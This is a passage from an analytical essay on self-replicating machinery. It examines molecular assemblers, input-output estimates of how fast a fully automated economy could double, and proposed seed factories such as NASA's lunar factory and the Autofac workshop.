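The largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, laid out in an X on a surface. The Merkle–Freitas assembler would have 204 million atoms in a three-dimensional machine with moving parts. Building it two atoms at a time would take about 100 million operations. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, the error rate would have to be about one in 140 million. The rate for placing a single carbon pair is about one in 15. Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of 2%. Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by picking up silicon atoms that came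 loose during earlier operations.

Speed is as large a problem. If each operation took a minute, which is optimistic because every attempt needs several images, 100 million operations would take 190 years. Drexler's arm, at its calculated 500,000 atoms a second, would place all 204 million atoms in about seven minutes. The assembler is also supposed to work at room temperature, but the experiments took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, except for 100 of the silicon removals, which took place at 77 degrees above it.

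Other groups work with machines that assemble themselves in liquid. Kopperger and colleagues, in *A self-assembled nanoscale robotic arm controlled by electric fields* (2018), built a 25-nanometre arm out of DNA and moved it between chosen positions within milliseconds. It can carry molecules across its platform but does not build anything. Lewandowski and colleagues, in *Sequence-Specific Peptide Synthesis by an Artificial Small-Molecule Machine* (2013), made a machine that does build. A molecular ring moves along a thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. About 10¹⁸ of these machines working in parallel produced milligrams of product, but each took hours to add one amino acid, while a ribosome adds a dozen or more every second. Chemists also had to do most of the work themselves, by making the thread with the amino acids already in the right order.

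None of these machines makes any of its own parts, so their closure is essentially zero. The Ottawa tools come from ordinary chemical synthesis, and each works only once. A laboratory microscope in a refrigerated vacuum chamber moves them. Living cells are the only molecular systems that can build all their own machinery.

### How to build the first one

A molecular assembler could build another, but nobody has the tools to build the first one. Engineers call this problem bootstrapping. The National Research Council also said that these structures might be easy to build, but only with tools that do not yet exist.

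One possible route is to use a large tool, a microscope, to build the first small machine atom by atom, as the Ottawa experiments are eventually meant to do. Starting with the simplest possible machine would make this easier, but perhaps not easy enough. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* notes that Drexler's arm has 4 million atoms even without its base, gripper and motors, and that a simple replicating system is unlikely to have fewer than 10 million. Even if the first Merkle–Freitas assembler worked and doubled every nine days, it would need 58 doublings, or about 17 months, to become a kilogram of assemblers.

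The other route starts with biology. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed designing proteins that would fold into the first machines able to position reactive molecules. Researchers can already modify existing protein machinery. By 2006, for example, they had altered a rotating protein motor so that adding zinc stops it and removing the zinc restarts it. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler described a sequence in which self-assembled machines working in liquid would build machines with better control, which would build still better ones, until the machinery no longer needed the liquid.

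Drexler (2015) sketched what the early machines in this sequence might look like, in slides for a workshop at the US Department of Energy. Each would be about 100 nanometres across, so a gram would contain around 10¹⁵ of them. Signals from outside would step them through their movements more than a thousand times a second, and building blocks would reach them through the surrounding liquid. He tentatively suggested that they might produce their own mass in a day. *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023), from a Foresight Institute workshop, proposes a similar starting point, a molecular printer that puts ready-made molecular blocks in chosen positions. Machines like these would be far from closed, because chemists or engineered cells would have to make the blocks.

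In his more recent essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine the speed of progress. He also describes a long chain of developments, from protein engineering through several further generations of materials and devices. Better design would reduce the time spent on machines that don't work. But a designer also has to learn which reactions are reliable, and at present that takes microscopes, vacuum chambers, purified chemicals and silicon wafers, all of which come from ordinary factories.

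## How fast existing industry could reproduce itself

Input-output analysis can be used to estimate how fast ordinary factories could reproduce themselves without human workers, based on official statistics on what each industry buys and owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for war.

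An input-output table lists what each industry buys for each dollar of output it sells, such as the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy to make aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Growth depends on all three, because an industry uses up its inputs, has to replace worn-out equipment, and needs additional equipment before it can produce more.

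### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy, and has one kind of machine that can do either job. A machine in the machine industry builds one new machine a year, using one unit of energy. A machine in the energy industry generates four units a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the economy has 125 machines, the best arrangement is for 100 to build machines and 25 to generate energy. The 25 generate 100 units of energy, exactly what the others need to build 100 new machines a year. Wear removes 12.5 machines a year, so the net gain is 87.5, or 70% of the stock. If new machines join the two industries in the same proportions, the economy keeps growing at 0.7 per year and doubles about once a year.

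Other arrangements are slower. With 60 machines building and 65 generating, most of the energy goes to waste and the stock grows at 0.38 per year. With 115 building and 10 generating, there is only enough energy for 40 new machines a year, and the stock grows at 0.22. An unbalanced economy can expand one industry very fast for a while. If all new machines join the 60 builders, the number of builders grows at 0.9 per year. But once the builders need all the available energy, the energy industry has to grow too, and the economy can sustain growth of no more than 0.7 per year.

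This maximum is the Von Neumann growth rate. For any number of industries, it is the growth rate g at which some mix of outputs satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the inputs used up per unit of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment and buildings needed per unit of yearly output. The equation assumes that people consume none of the output. In the two-industry economy, making one new machine a year requires 1.25 existing machines, so the equation reduces to 1 = 1.25 × (g + 0.1), which gives g = 0.7.

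### A doubling time of about a year

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (revised May 2026), Binder solves this equation for 398 US industries. Most of his data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, and the input-output tables are for 2017. The data cover about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings, and he adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities.

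The growth rate depends on how many hours a week the equipment runs. If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the rate would be 0.61 per year. In an emergency, plants could run around the clock, stopping only for things like maintenance and tool changes, and the rate would be 0.85. If no machine ever stopped, it would be 1.38. Binder expects the rate for an automated economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

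Factories would have to build robots and computers to replace workers, so Binder adds both to the model as extra industries. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it works around the clock. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where $425,000 of servers, buildings and cooling equipment replaces about 130 workers. These costs lower the emergency rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, which gives a doubling time of ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to a year and a half.

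The computing cost is the less certain of the two. It is based on the assumption that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the central value in a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If the range extends by the same factor in both directions, the requirement could be 100 times higher, which the tenfold test does not cover.

Binder then adds other costs one at a time:

| Costs included | Emergency operation | Doubling time | Machines never stop | Doubling time |
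|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 per year | 10 months | 1.38 per year | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Building delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

The third row assumes that mining, including oil and gas, needs twice as much equipment per unit of output as it does today. For metals alone, this would be cautious. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper, one of the scarcer metals, and nearly all of it is still in use, so an economy twice the size would need about as much again. The copper content of the ore would fall from about 0.5% to 0.37%, and miners would have to process correspondingly more rock. At ten times the present economy, it would be down to about 0.15%. Below roughly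 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and is much harder to extract. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings.

Oil is scarcer. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building enough equipment for an economy four times the size would use up most of the rest. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore also calculates rates for an economy that runs entirely on electricity, using projected 2030 costs. Nuclear power gives 0.50 per year, and solar power with four hours of battery storage gives 0.45, both before building delays. Four hours of storage would not last through a night, so a reliable solar grid would grow more slowly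 still. The table's 0.70 is therefore too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels but still builds power plants much as people do now. In his later article, Binder puts that economy's doubling time closer to two years than one. (The solar design that could double in weeks depends on lighter panels and factories that nobody has built.)

Construction delays slow growth here, as they did in Binder's solar power system. A delay of τ years multiplies the effective amount of equipment needed by e^(gτ), so in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year delay has the same effect as needing four times as much equipment. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders install the last materials just before a factory opens, so the average delay is only about half the construction time, and six months allows a year for construction. Most factories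 now take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

How much people would consume is harder to predict. The last row of the table uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This figure is close to what half of 0.79 would give, so it seems to leave out mining costs and delays. With both included, doubling takes more than two years at emergency hours.

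The results do not depend much on using US data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at present working hours for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables, and set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. Growth rates in the other 16 ranged from 0.39 per year in Germany (doubling in 21 months) to 0.68 in France (doubling in 12 months).

### Changing what the economy makes

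Today's economy could not grow this fast at first, because it makes too little of what growth requires. Machinery accounts for 1.1% of US output but would account for 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates how long the shift would take. Binder groups the economy into 71 industries, keeps consumption at its present level, and imagines a planner choosing how much to invest in each industry. The planner's goal hardly matters. For example, a planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years would do best to build up machinery and metals first, let the economy grow with the mix of industries that expands fastest, and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey will similarly go out of the way to reach a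 motorway.

Machinery and metal production would double within months. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, would take longest among the industries that matter most for growth, because they are already large and need a great deal of equipment. Binder uses them as a rough measure of the whole economy:

| Time for utilities to double, including robot and computing costs | First doubling | Second | Third |
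|---|---|---|---|
| Present working hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Emergency operation | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

These times leave out building delays. With an average delay of six months and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at emergency hours, and the second takes another 2.3 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output does not help, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. Demolishing offices and shops for their materials saves a few months at most.

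Investing much less would delay growth by only a few years. In a simpler version of the model, investors put part of the existing economy's output into a separate, fully automated one. Total production doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of output each year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. The automated economy doubles about once a year, so it makes up for an investment 130 times smaller in about seven years.

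The planner in the main model makes no mistakes and starts with automation that already works everywhere. Real investors would need time to learn how to build automated factories, so the first doubling could well take longer. On the other hand, industry might already have moved towards robots and machinery by the time full automation became possible.

### Using faster methods of production

Companies chose the production methods of 2017 when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow with a different selection of present or past methods.

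The safest change is to remove what factories provide for people, such as offices, driver's cabs and personnel departments. With building times as short as the fastest on record, this change alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, or a doubling in nine and a half months. Running average factories more like the best ones raises the rate slightly more.

Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could raise the growth rate more, for the same reason that Binder's solar panels need to last only a year. The economy could also use more labour and less equipment, because robots and computers would cost only about 8% of present wages. All these changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 per year, or a doubling time of about six months, depending on how flimsy the equipment can be.

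Older production methods are another way to use less equipment. US input-output tables go back to 1947, and the Von Neumann growth rate calculated from them, assuming free labour, has more than halved since then. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill employed far more people than a modern one, but robots could do those jobs cheaply.

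Binder tests this by treating five years between 1947 and 2017 as separate islands. Each island makes goods by the methods of its own year and can trade those that have changed little, such as aluminium. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it sends to the others. Binder uses a computer program to work out which island should make each of the 97 goods he considers comparable. If he allows trade only in the goods that are easiest to compare and removes what factories provide for people, the growth rate is 1.12 per year, a doubling in seven and a half months. With all 97 goods, better management and short-lived equipment, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84, a doubling in under five months.

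His central range is 1 to 2 per year, or doubling times of four to eight months. These figures assume that people consume nothing, and he did not recalculate the effect of resource depletion. The faster end also combines several uncertain adjustments. For example, comparisons of goods across 70 years often use inflation-adjusted sales rather than tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and an old machine tool may not be able to make modern parts.

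Delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose an economy produces r times its own equipment each year, but new equipment takes half a year to start working. The economy grows at 0.70 per year if r is 1 and 2.65 per year if r is 10. Making the machines ten times as productive therefore makes growth less than four times faster, and much shorter doubling times would also require getting new equipment working much sooner.

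### Two simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar reach a doubling time of about a year in two other ways. The first divides the physical capital in US manufacturing by the value that manufacturing adds each year. They cite BEA figures of $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion for 2022, but must mean trillions, since the BEA data that Binder uses show about $27 trillion of private capital across all US industries. The mistake does not affect the ratio, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (Their summary table also prints the formula upside down.)

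They then adjust this figure to roughly a year or less. Slow construction and the cost of replacing workers would lengthen the doubling time, but factories could run day and night, and AI management might shorten it by a factor of two to four. This simple estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturers, which input-output analysis includes.

Their second estimate starts with how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the manufacturer would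 have only about a year to recover that cost, so each robot's share would be ten times as large. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would do the engineering and management cheaply.

This second estimate, to which they give less weight, is weaker because it uses present wages to value a robot's work. Those wages would fall if robots became plentiful, even though the robots would build things just as fast. The main text puts the first doubling times on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

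The two estimates are not fully independent of Binder's. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series.

### Economists' models of automated growth

Economists had already found that full automation could make growth much faster. In standard models, extra machines add less and less to output when the number of workers stays the same. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears and output rises in proportion to capital. The economy then grows at a rate of

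g = sa − d,

where s is the share of output reinvested, a is yearly output per dollar of capital, and d is the rate of wear. Davidson and Hadshar's manufacturing figures give a = 0.48. With full reinvestment and no wear, capital would double in 17 months, somewhat sooner than their two years because new equipment starts producing at once.

Hanson used a similar model in the late 1990s. He assumed that computers running copies of human minds could replace skilled workers, and concluded that the world economy might double within months. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research as well would speed up that increase, but automating research alone might not cause it.

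These models agree with Binder's main result, but they also share his main assumption, that machines can do every job production needs. Input-output analysis adds a growth rate based on the inputs real industries use, but it gives no further reason to expect full automation.

### Can machines do every job?

The result could be very different if people still had to do some of the work. Jones and Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates both production and research. Growth speeds up, but remarkably slowly. The tasks people still do, which they call "weak links", hold back total output even after machines have taken over most other tasks.

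Binder replies that workers who lose their old jobs could move into the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the last task. But if people still had to do a third of the work, production could grow only threefold, or fewer than two doublings. Binder also assumes that displaced office workers and drivers could all learn whatever jobs were left.

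Binder assumes full automation without trying to show when it will happen. He writes that current AI systems are not close to doing everything people can do, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. But he argues that once AI systems can do all this, robots would follow soon after. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can already do delicate work under skilled control. An AI able to do any remote job could provide that control. This is good evidence that hardware would not block automation everywhere, but it does not show that robots could do every job in a steel mill or chip plant reliably and cheaply.

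### Would chips hold everything back?

In the discussion of Part 1, one reader suggested that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck. Chip plants are expensive, take years to build, and depend on very specialised equipment. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips would be only a small share of the equipment in the fastest-growing economy, and that it could compensate for long delays by building a larger chip industry.

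A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an economy would grow at 0.7 per year without delays, and chip plants are 5% of its equipment. If chip plants take two years to start working and everything else starts at once, the economy needs about three and a half times as many chip plants, but its growth rate falls only to about 0.62 per year.

However, this applies to an economy that already has enough chip plants. The reader worried that extra spending might not expand such a complex industry quickly enough to reach that point. Part 2 can't resolve this because its 71 industries are too broad, grouping chips with other electronics. Binder acknowledged that he had not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be easier to produce in large numbers. That would help machines that need only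 simple controllers, but the AI directing them might still need advanced chips. Chips are therefore a more serious threat to the first few doublings than to the eventual growth rate.

### Who would buy the output?

Another reader asked whether consumers would want so many goods. Much of the output wouldn't be for consumers, because in the fastest-growing mix, factories mostly make machines, metals and buildings for other factories.

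People would eventually want something in return for their investment, and they might want far more than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That alone would justify more than three doublings. Further growth would need another motive. Binder expects companies and countries to keep investing for fear of falling behind competitors, and other readers mentioned arms races. Limited demand could therefore end the growth eventually, but it probably wouldn't prevent it from starting.

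### Possible or likely?

Another criticism comes from a forum post sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder. The poster wrote that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

The complaint is fair about the calculations, which give only a maximum growth rate. Binder's argument that such growth is likely is political. He argues that a country that allowed robots to multiply would become vastly richer within a few years, so a ban would have to cover every country and last indefinitely. This makes a permanent worldwide ban look difficult, but regulation, war or a shortage of investment, which input-output tables don't include, could still delay growth for years.

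### Where smaller machines would fit in

Input-output analysis doesn't directly show whether smaller machines would do better, because its recipes describe existing industries. Making all the machines smaller would change most of the recipes.

The engineer who proposed the Autofac workshop too started with a doubling time of about a year, for a machine shop with human staff. Continuous operation and shorter-lived equipment helped to reduce it, but smaller size reduced it more than any other single change. Some processes, such as heating in ovens, would not speed up in the same way. He answered the objection that tiny products have little value by arguing that a miniature economy could spend nearly all its effort on growing and use a small part of its capacity to make full-sized goods.

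The mathematics doesn't favour large machines. Binder's program for choosing between old and new production methods could just as easily choose between large and small machines, and it would select the small ones if they allowed faster growth. But this would require data on what a complete miniature industry consumes, what equipment it holds and how fast that equipment wears out, and nobody has built such an industry to measure.

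The equation also sets no minimum size for the economy. It gives the same growth rate for an economy a millionth the size of today's, with a millionth of a chip plant in it. A real chip plant can't be divided that way, so the Von Neumann growth rate cannot show how small a self-copying set of factories could be.

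## The smallest set of factories that can copy itself

The size of the smallest self-copying set of factories depends mainly on how much it can import. Designers have proposed starting sets weighing from 50 kilograms to 100 tonnes, and the lightest all rely on imported parts.

Suppose a set of factories makes a share c of its own mass and imports the rest. Each imported kilogram then yields 1/(1 − c) kilograms of new machinery. The table applies this to a 100-tonne set that doubles ten times, to 102,400 tonnes.

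| Share of its mass the set makes | New machinery per imported kilogram | Total imports over ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 kg | 30,690 tonnes |
| 90% | 10 kg | 10,230 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 kg | 4,092 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 kg | 1,023 tonnes |

Freitas and Merkle report that studies before NASA's lunar factory assumed a set of factories could supply at most 90 to 96% of its own materials. A set at 96% needs two-fifths of the imports that a set at 90% needs, but in both cases imports have to grow as fast as the factories do. A 100-tonne set that supplies 96% of its materials and doubles every year needs 4 tonnes of imports in the first year and 2,048 tonnes in the tenth. If it got only 4 tonnes every year, it would add 100 tonnes a year and weigh 1,100 tonnes after a decade.

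### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Closure by mass can make a design look more complete than it is, because the lightest parts are often the hardest to make. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, first published in 2013) describes a lunar industry that starts crude and improves over several generations. According to the paper's equipment list, reproduced in Tolley's essay on the website Centauri Dreams, the first set weighs 7.7 tonnes, including only 390 kg of electronics. If the electronics were the only import, the set would be 95% closed by mass. But the chip plant in NASA's design weighs 7 tonnes, so adding one to make the electronics locally would nearly double the mass of the seed.

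The chip plant would also have to be copied, and the other machines may not be able to make all of its parts. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore check for gaps in closure repeatedly, since each machine added to fill one gap may open others.

Bearings are difficult because they have to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. The plaster moulds in NASA's design are accurate only to about a tenth of a millimetre, so another machine has to finish the parts. Cutting tools have to be harder than the steel they cut, and they wear out. In the comments on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer who proposed the Autofac workshop argues that accuracy doesn't have to decline from one copy to the next. Between about 1750 and 1840, toolmakers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones. But an automated workshop would have to repeat some of that work in every generation.

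Rare elements are a problem for any seed that has to get its materials from local rock. Tungsten, which many hard tools contain, makes up about one part per million of the Earth's crust. Extracting a kilogram of it from ordinary rock would mean processing at least a thousand tonnes. Industry avoids this by mining the few places where tungsten is concentrated, but a small seed can't have a mine in every such place.

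### Five designs

The five designs below all use ordinary machinery instead of molecular machines. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes the only one meant to travel, a spacecraft that would copy itself at asteroids.

| Design | Seed | Copying time | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | No materials or parts |
| Lackner and Wendt's desert machines | Robots of about 20 kg, plus ovens, tracks and solar cells | Doubles every 3 to 6 months | None intended |
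| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | 7.7 tonnes | About 2 years per generation | Electronics, then only chips, then nothing |
| Borgue and Hein's asteroid probe | 70 kg | – | 23 kg per copy |
| Autofac | 50 kg | About 5 weeks | At first all its materials, later 1 kg per copy |

The NASA group assumed a mass of 100 tonnes for its lunar factory's seed, without adding up the masses of the machines. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group chose this figure partly because rockets could plausibly deliver that much, and partly because earlier studies and a former head of NASA had used similar figures. Many of the machines also seemed to become less practical at smaller sizes. The group assumed the one-year copying time for similar reasons.

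After landing, robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to pave a platform 120 metres across. Other robots would dig soil from around the platform and carry it to a chemical plant, which would use acid to extract the useful elements. Other machines would cast and finish parts, and robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells. On paper, the factory could make every material it needed to copy itself, because the designers left out exotic elements.

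Closure in parts is the weakest assumption. An appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, notes that proving it would require a list of every screw and spring, which would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. The appendix instead estimates that the seed has about a million parts of a thousand kinds, weighing 100 grams on average. Industry uses some 300 fabrication techniques. The designers chose four they thought were enough for copying: plaster casting, laser machining, depositing metal from vapour, and extrusion. One casting robot would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds for a year. That might be possible for brackets and gears, but the appendix doesn't show that the four techniques could produce the lasers, motors and sensors the factory also needs.

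Another group, the Telefactors Working Group, illustrated the benefit of self-copying with the task of making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. Freitas and Merkle report that a 100-tonne plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years to make them. A plant that started at the same size, doubled every year for 12 years and then switched to making solar cells would finish about a year and a half after the switch.

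Lackner and Wendt propose a colony of specialised robots instead of one large factory. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes the robots as suitcase-sized. Some scrape up the top inch of desert soil, and others carry it to ovens as hot as 2,300°C that separate the ten most common elements. Freitas and Merkle explain that using only common elements keeps energy use down, because the machines don't have to process much more soil than they turn into products.

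Only the whole colony can copy itself, so the seed is much heavier than one 20 kg robot. The plan has one robot for every 10 square metres, running on ceramic tracks between ovens 8 metres long. If the smallest working colony had 100 robots, it would cover 1,000 square metres, and the robots would weigh two tonnes, not counting the ovens and solar cells. The plan's weakest assumption is that ten elements are enough for everything in the colony. Lackner and Wendt don't say which elements the robots, high-temperature sensors or chip plant would contain. They also acknowledge that hydrogen could leak from the ovens and explode in air.

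In the lunar industry proposed by Metzger and colleagues, the first set of machines would not copy itself completely. It has five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth would control at first. The printers make 4 kg of parts an hour, so they could produce everything except the electronics for a second set in about 76 days of continuous running, or five months if they ran only in sunlight. A two-year generation leaves time for assembly and repairs, and for building larger and more varied machines.

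The machines made on the Moon would at first be worse than the imported ones. The second generation would still import complete electronics boxes. By the third, the industry would make its own circuit boards and import only chips, and by the fifth, about a decade after the start, it would make chips too. Tolley writes that the industry's assets double every year. The paper's abstract gives a slower case with the least landed mass, in which 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years become an industry of 156 tonnes. If that took the full 20 years, the average doubling time would be more than four years. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes landed, the industry could reach 40,000 tonnes.

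The plan depends most on a young industry being able to build a chip plant. Today's most advanced chip-printing machines weigh about 150 tonnes each, roughly as much as the entire industry in the cheapest case. The lunar industry would have to make far simpler chips, and its robots would have to run on them.

Borgue and Hein's asteroid probe is designed for only partial closure. It would print each copy's mechanical parts from a paste of metal powder and an organic binder, both taken from asteroids. It would carry electronics and solar cells from Earth for the copies and stop copying when they ran out.

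Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could make about 70% of its mass, or 47 of its 70 kg. That seems too high, because the 47 kg includes all of the mining and printing equipment, but in their own list of components, the wiring and the electrical parts of the motors in that equipment must come from Earth. Copying also saves little mass. A conventional probe without mining or printing equipment would weigh 25 kg, and the imported parts for each copy weigh 23 kg. Each copy therefore saves only 2 kg of launch mass, so it takes more than 20 copies to make up for the original's extra 45 kg, whereas Borgue and Hein expect a benefit from roughly a dozen probes.

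*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes sending four robots and a modest package of supplies on a single rocket, then having the robots build thousands more from asteroid material. If each new robot needed even one kilogram of imported electronics, the package would have to contain several tonnes of them.

The Autofac workshop would take in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and turn out a 50 kg copy of itself and some scrap. At first it would supply the labour for its copy but none of the material. With its own source of steel, it would import about a kilogram per copy, mostly electronics, wire, abrasives and other non-steel parts.

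The five-week copying time assumes that robots are clumsier than human machinists and take twice as long to do the same work. That allowance may be too small. One commenter had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to step in. The commenter said no robot could yet do routine jobs such as changing cutting tips and clearing tangled metal shavings.

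### What engineers have built

Machines have so far done only separate parts of their own copying.

| System | Parts it makes for a copy | Assembly it does |
|---|---|---|
| LEGO robot (2002–2003) | None | All of it, from four finished modules |
| RepRap 3D printer | Its plastic parts | None |
| Ellery's 3D-printed motors | Some motor cores and supports | None |
| Fanuc's robot factory (1998) | Some machined parts | Much of the final assembly of its robots |

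RepRap is a family of desktop printers that anyone can build. A RepRap can print plastic parts for another, but someone has to buy the motors, electronics and metal parts and assemble the printer. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* reports an attempt by Ellery's group to print the motors as well. By 2017 the group had printed motor cores from plastic filled with iron particles, and a supporting structure for a flat motor. They made the coils separately, using light to etch patterns, and people still assembled the motors. The group had not yet printed any electronics.

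Robot factories already use robots to make robots, but the parts come from outside suppliers. The Japanese company Fanuc opened one in 1981 with about 100 supervisory staff. Freitas and Merkle report that it lost money and closed, and that Fanuc tried again in 1998. In the new plant, a two-armed robot with a vision system and force sensors assembles smaller robots. Robots contain many wires and sensors, and Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that routing wires and fitting sensors remained largely manual work throughout industry.

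More recently, makers of humanoid robots have said they want their robots to help build more robots. In 2025, the US company Figure announced such a plan for its own factory. If the plan succeeded, robots would do some of the work in that factory, but people would still do most of the work at the mines, smelters and chip plants that supply it.

### Why closed sets tend to be large

A set of factories becomes larger as it approaches full closure, because it needs more kinds of machines. Many of these machines do one job very fast. Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) uses sellers' listings to calculate how long industrial machines take to make their own weight in products. A 25-tonne machine for making thin steel pipe takes two days. Nut-making machines take 10 to 26 days, and the lightest nuts take longest. Shubov estimates that a complete chain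 of metalworking machines would need 12 to 20 days.

These speeds help a large industry but are of little use to a small one. Suppose a 100-tonne factory that copies itself once a year needs a tonne of pipe for each copy. The pipe machine would make that in less than two hours and stand idle for the rest of the year, yet it would account for a quarter of the factory's mass. A factory with hundreds of such machines must be very large to keep them all busy.

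Smaller versions of the machines would help, but some processes work badly at small scale. A furnace holds heat in its volume and loses it through its walls. If a furnace shrinks to a tenth of its length, width and height but its walls stay equally thick, it holds a thousandth of the heat and loses it at a hundredth of the rate, so it cools ten times as fast. If the walls get thinner in proportion, it cools a hundred times as fast. Either way, the smaller furnace needs more energy for each kilogram of metal.

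For this reason, the Autofac's proposer guesses that a steel mill should melt at least a cubic metre at a time, which is enough steel for about 100 Autofacs. At five batches a day, one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, weighing 750 tonnes in total, that each made a copy every month. If only 100 Autofacs shared the mill, it would run for about five hours a month. So the smallest Autofac system that makes its own steel is much larger than a single 50 kg workshop, even if it still imports its electronics.

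### How cruder methods shrink the seed

General-purpose tools can replace many specialised machines, but they usually work more slowly. Shubov lists the weights and printing rates of several metal 3D printers. At those rates, a 97 kg model would take about a month to print its own weight in solid steel, and a 1,100 kg model would take between seven weeks and four months. A 600 kg model designed for fine detail would take between 21 months and nearly nine years. The pipe machine produces its own weight in two days, but it makes only pipe, while a printer can make thousands of different shapes.

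A factory that uses fewer materials also needs less equipment. Ellery's list for a lunar replicator includes iron, steel, nickel, tungsten, glass, ceramics and silicone, and largely avoids ordinary plastics. The Autofac would be 92% steel by weight. It would use steel cutting tools, which it could soften, reshape and harden again when they wore down, instead of the carbide tips that machine shops now prefer. A commenter objected that industry chose carbide and plastics because they are cheaper, so a workshop that avoids them will be less efficient. The commenter also pointed out that the steel for cutting tools contains uncommon metals too.

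Ellery would replace chips with vacuum tubes, the glass devices that early computers used as switches, because a simple factory could make tubes from materials on his list. His group has shown that a circuit with two artificial neurons can steer a small rover around obstacles, but controlling an entire factory would take a far larger circuit. ENIAC, a computer built in the 1940s, had about 18,000 tubes and weighed about 30 tonnes, while a modern chip has billions of transistors. Replicators with crude electronics would therefore need either very simple routines or outside computers to direct them.

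These simplifications make sense if the seed has to be small, as it does when it is launched by rocket. They are less useful if a larger seed is available. Suppose a one-tonne seed with crude tools doubles every two years, and a 100-tonne seed with better tools doubles every year. The small seed would take about 40 years to reach a million tonnes, and the large one about 13. Shrinking a seed by leaving out machines tends to slow its copying, whereas making the same machines smaller can speed it up, as it does in the Autofac.

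### Growing before the set is complete

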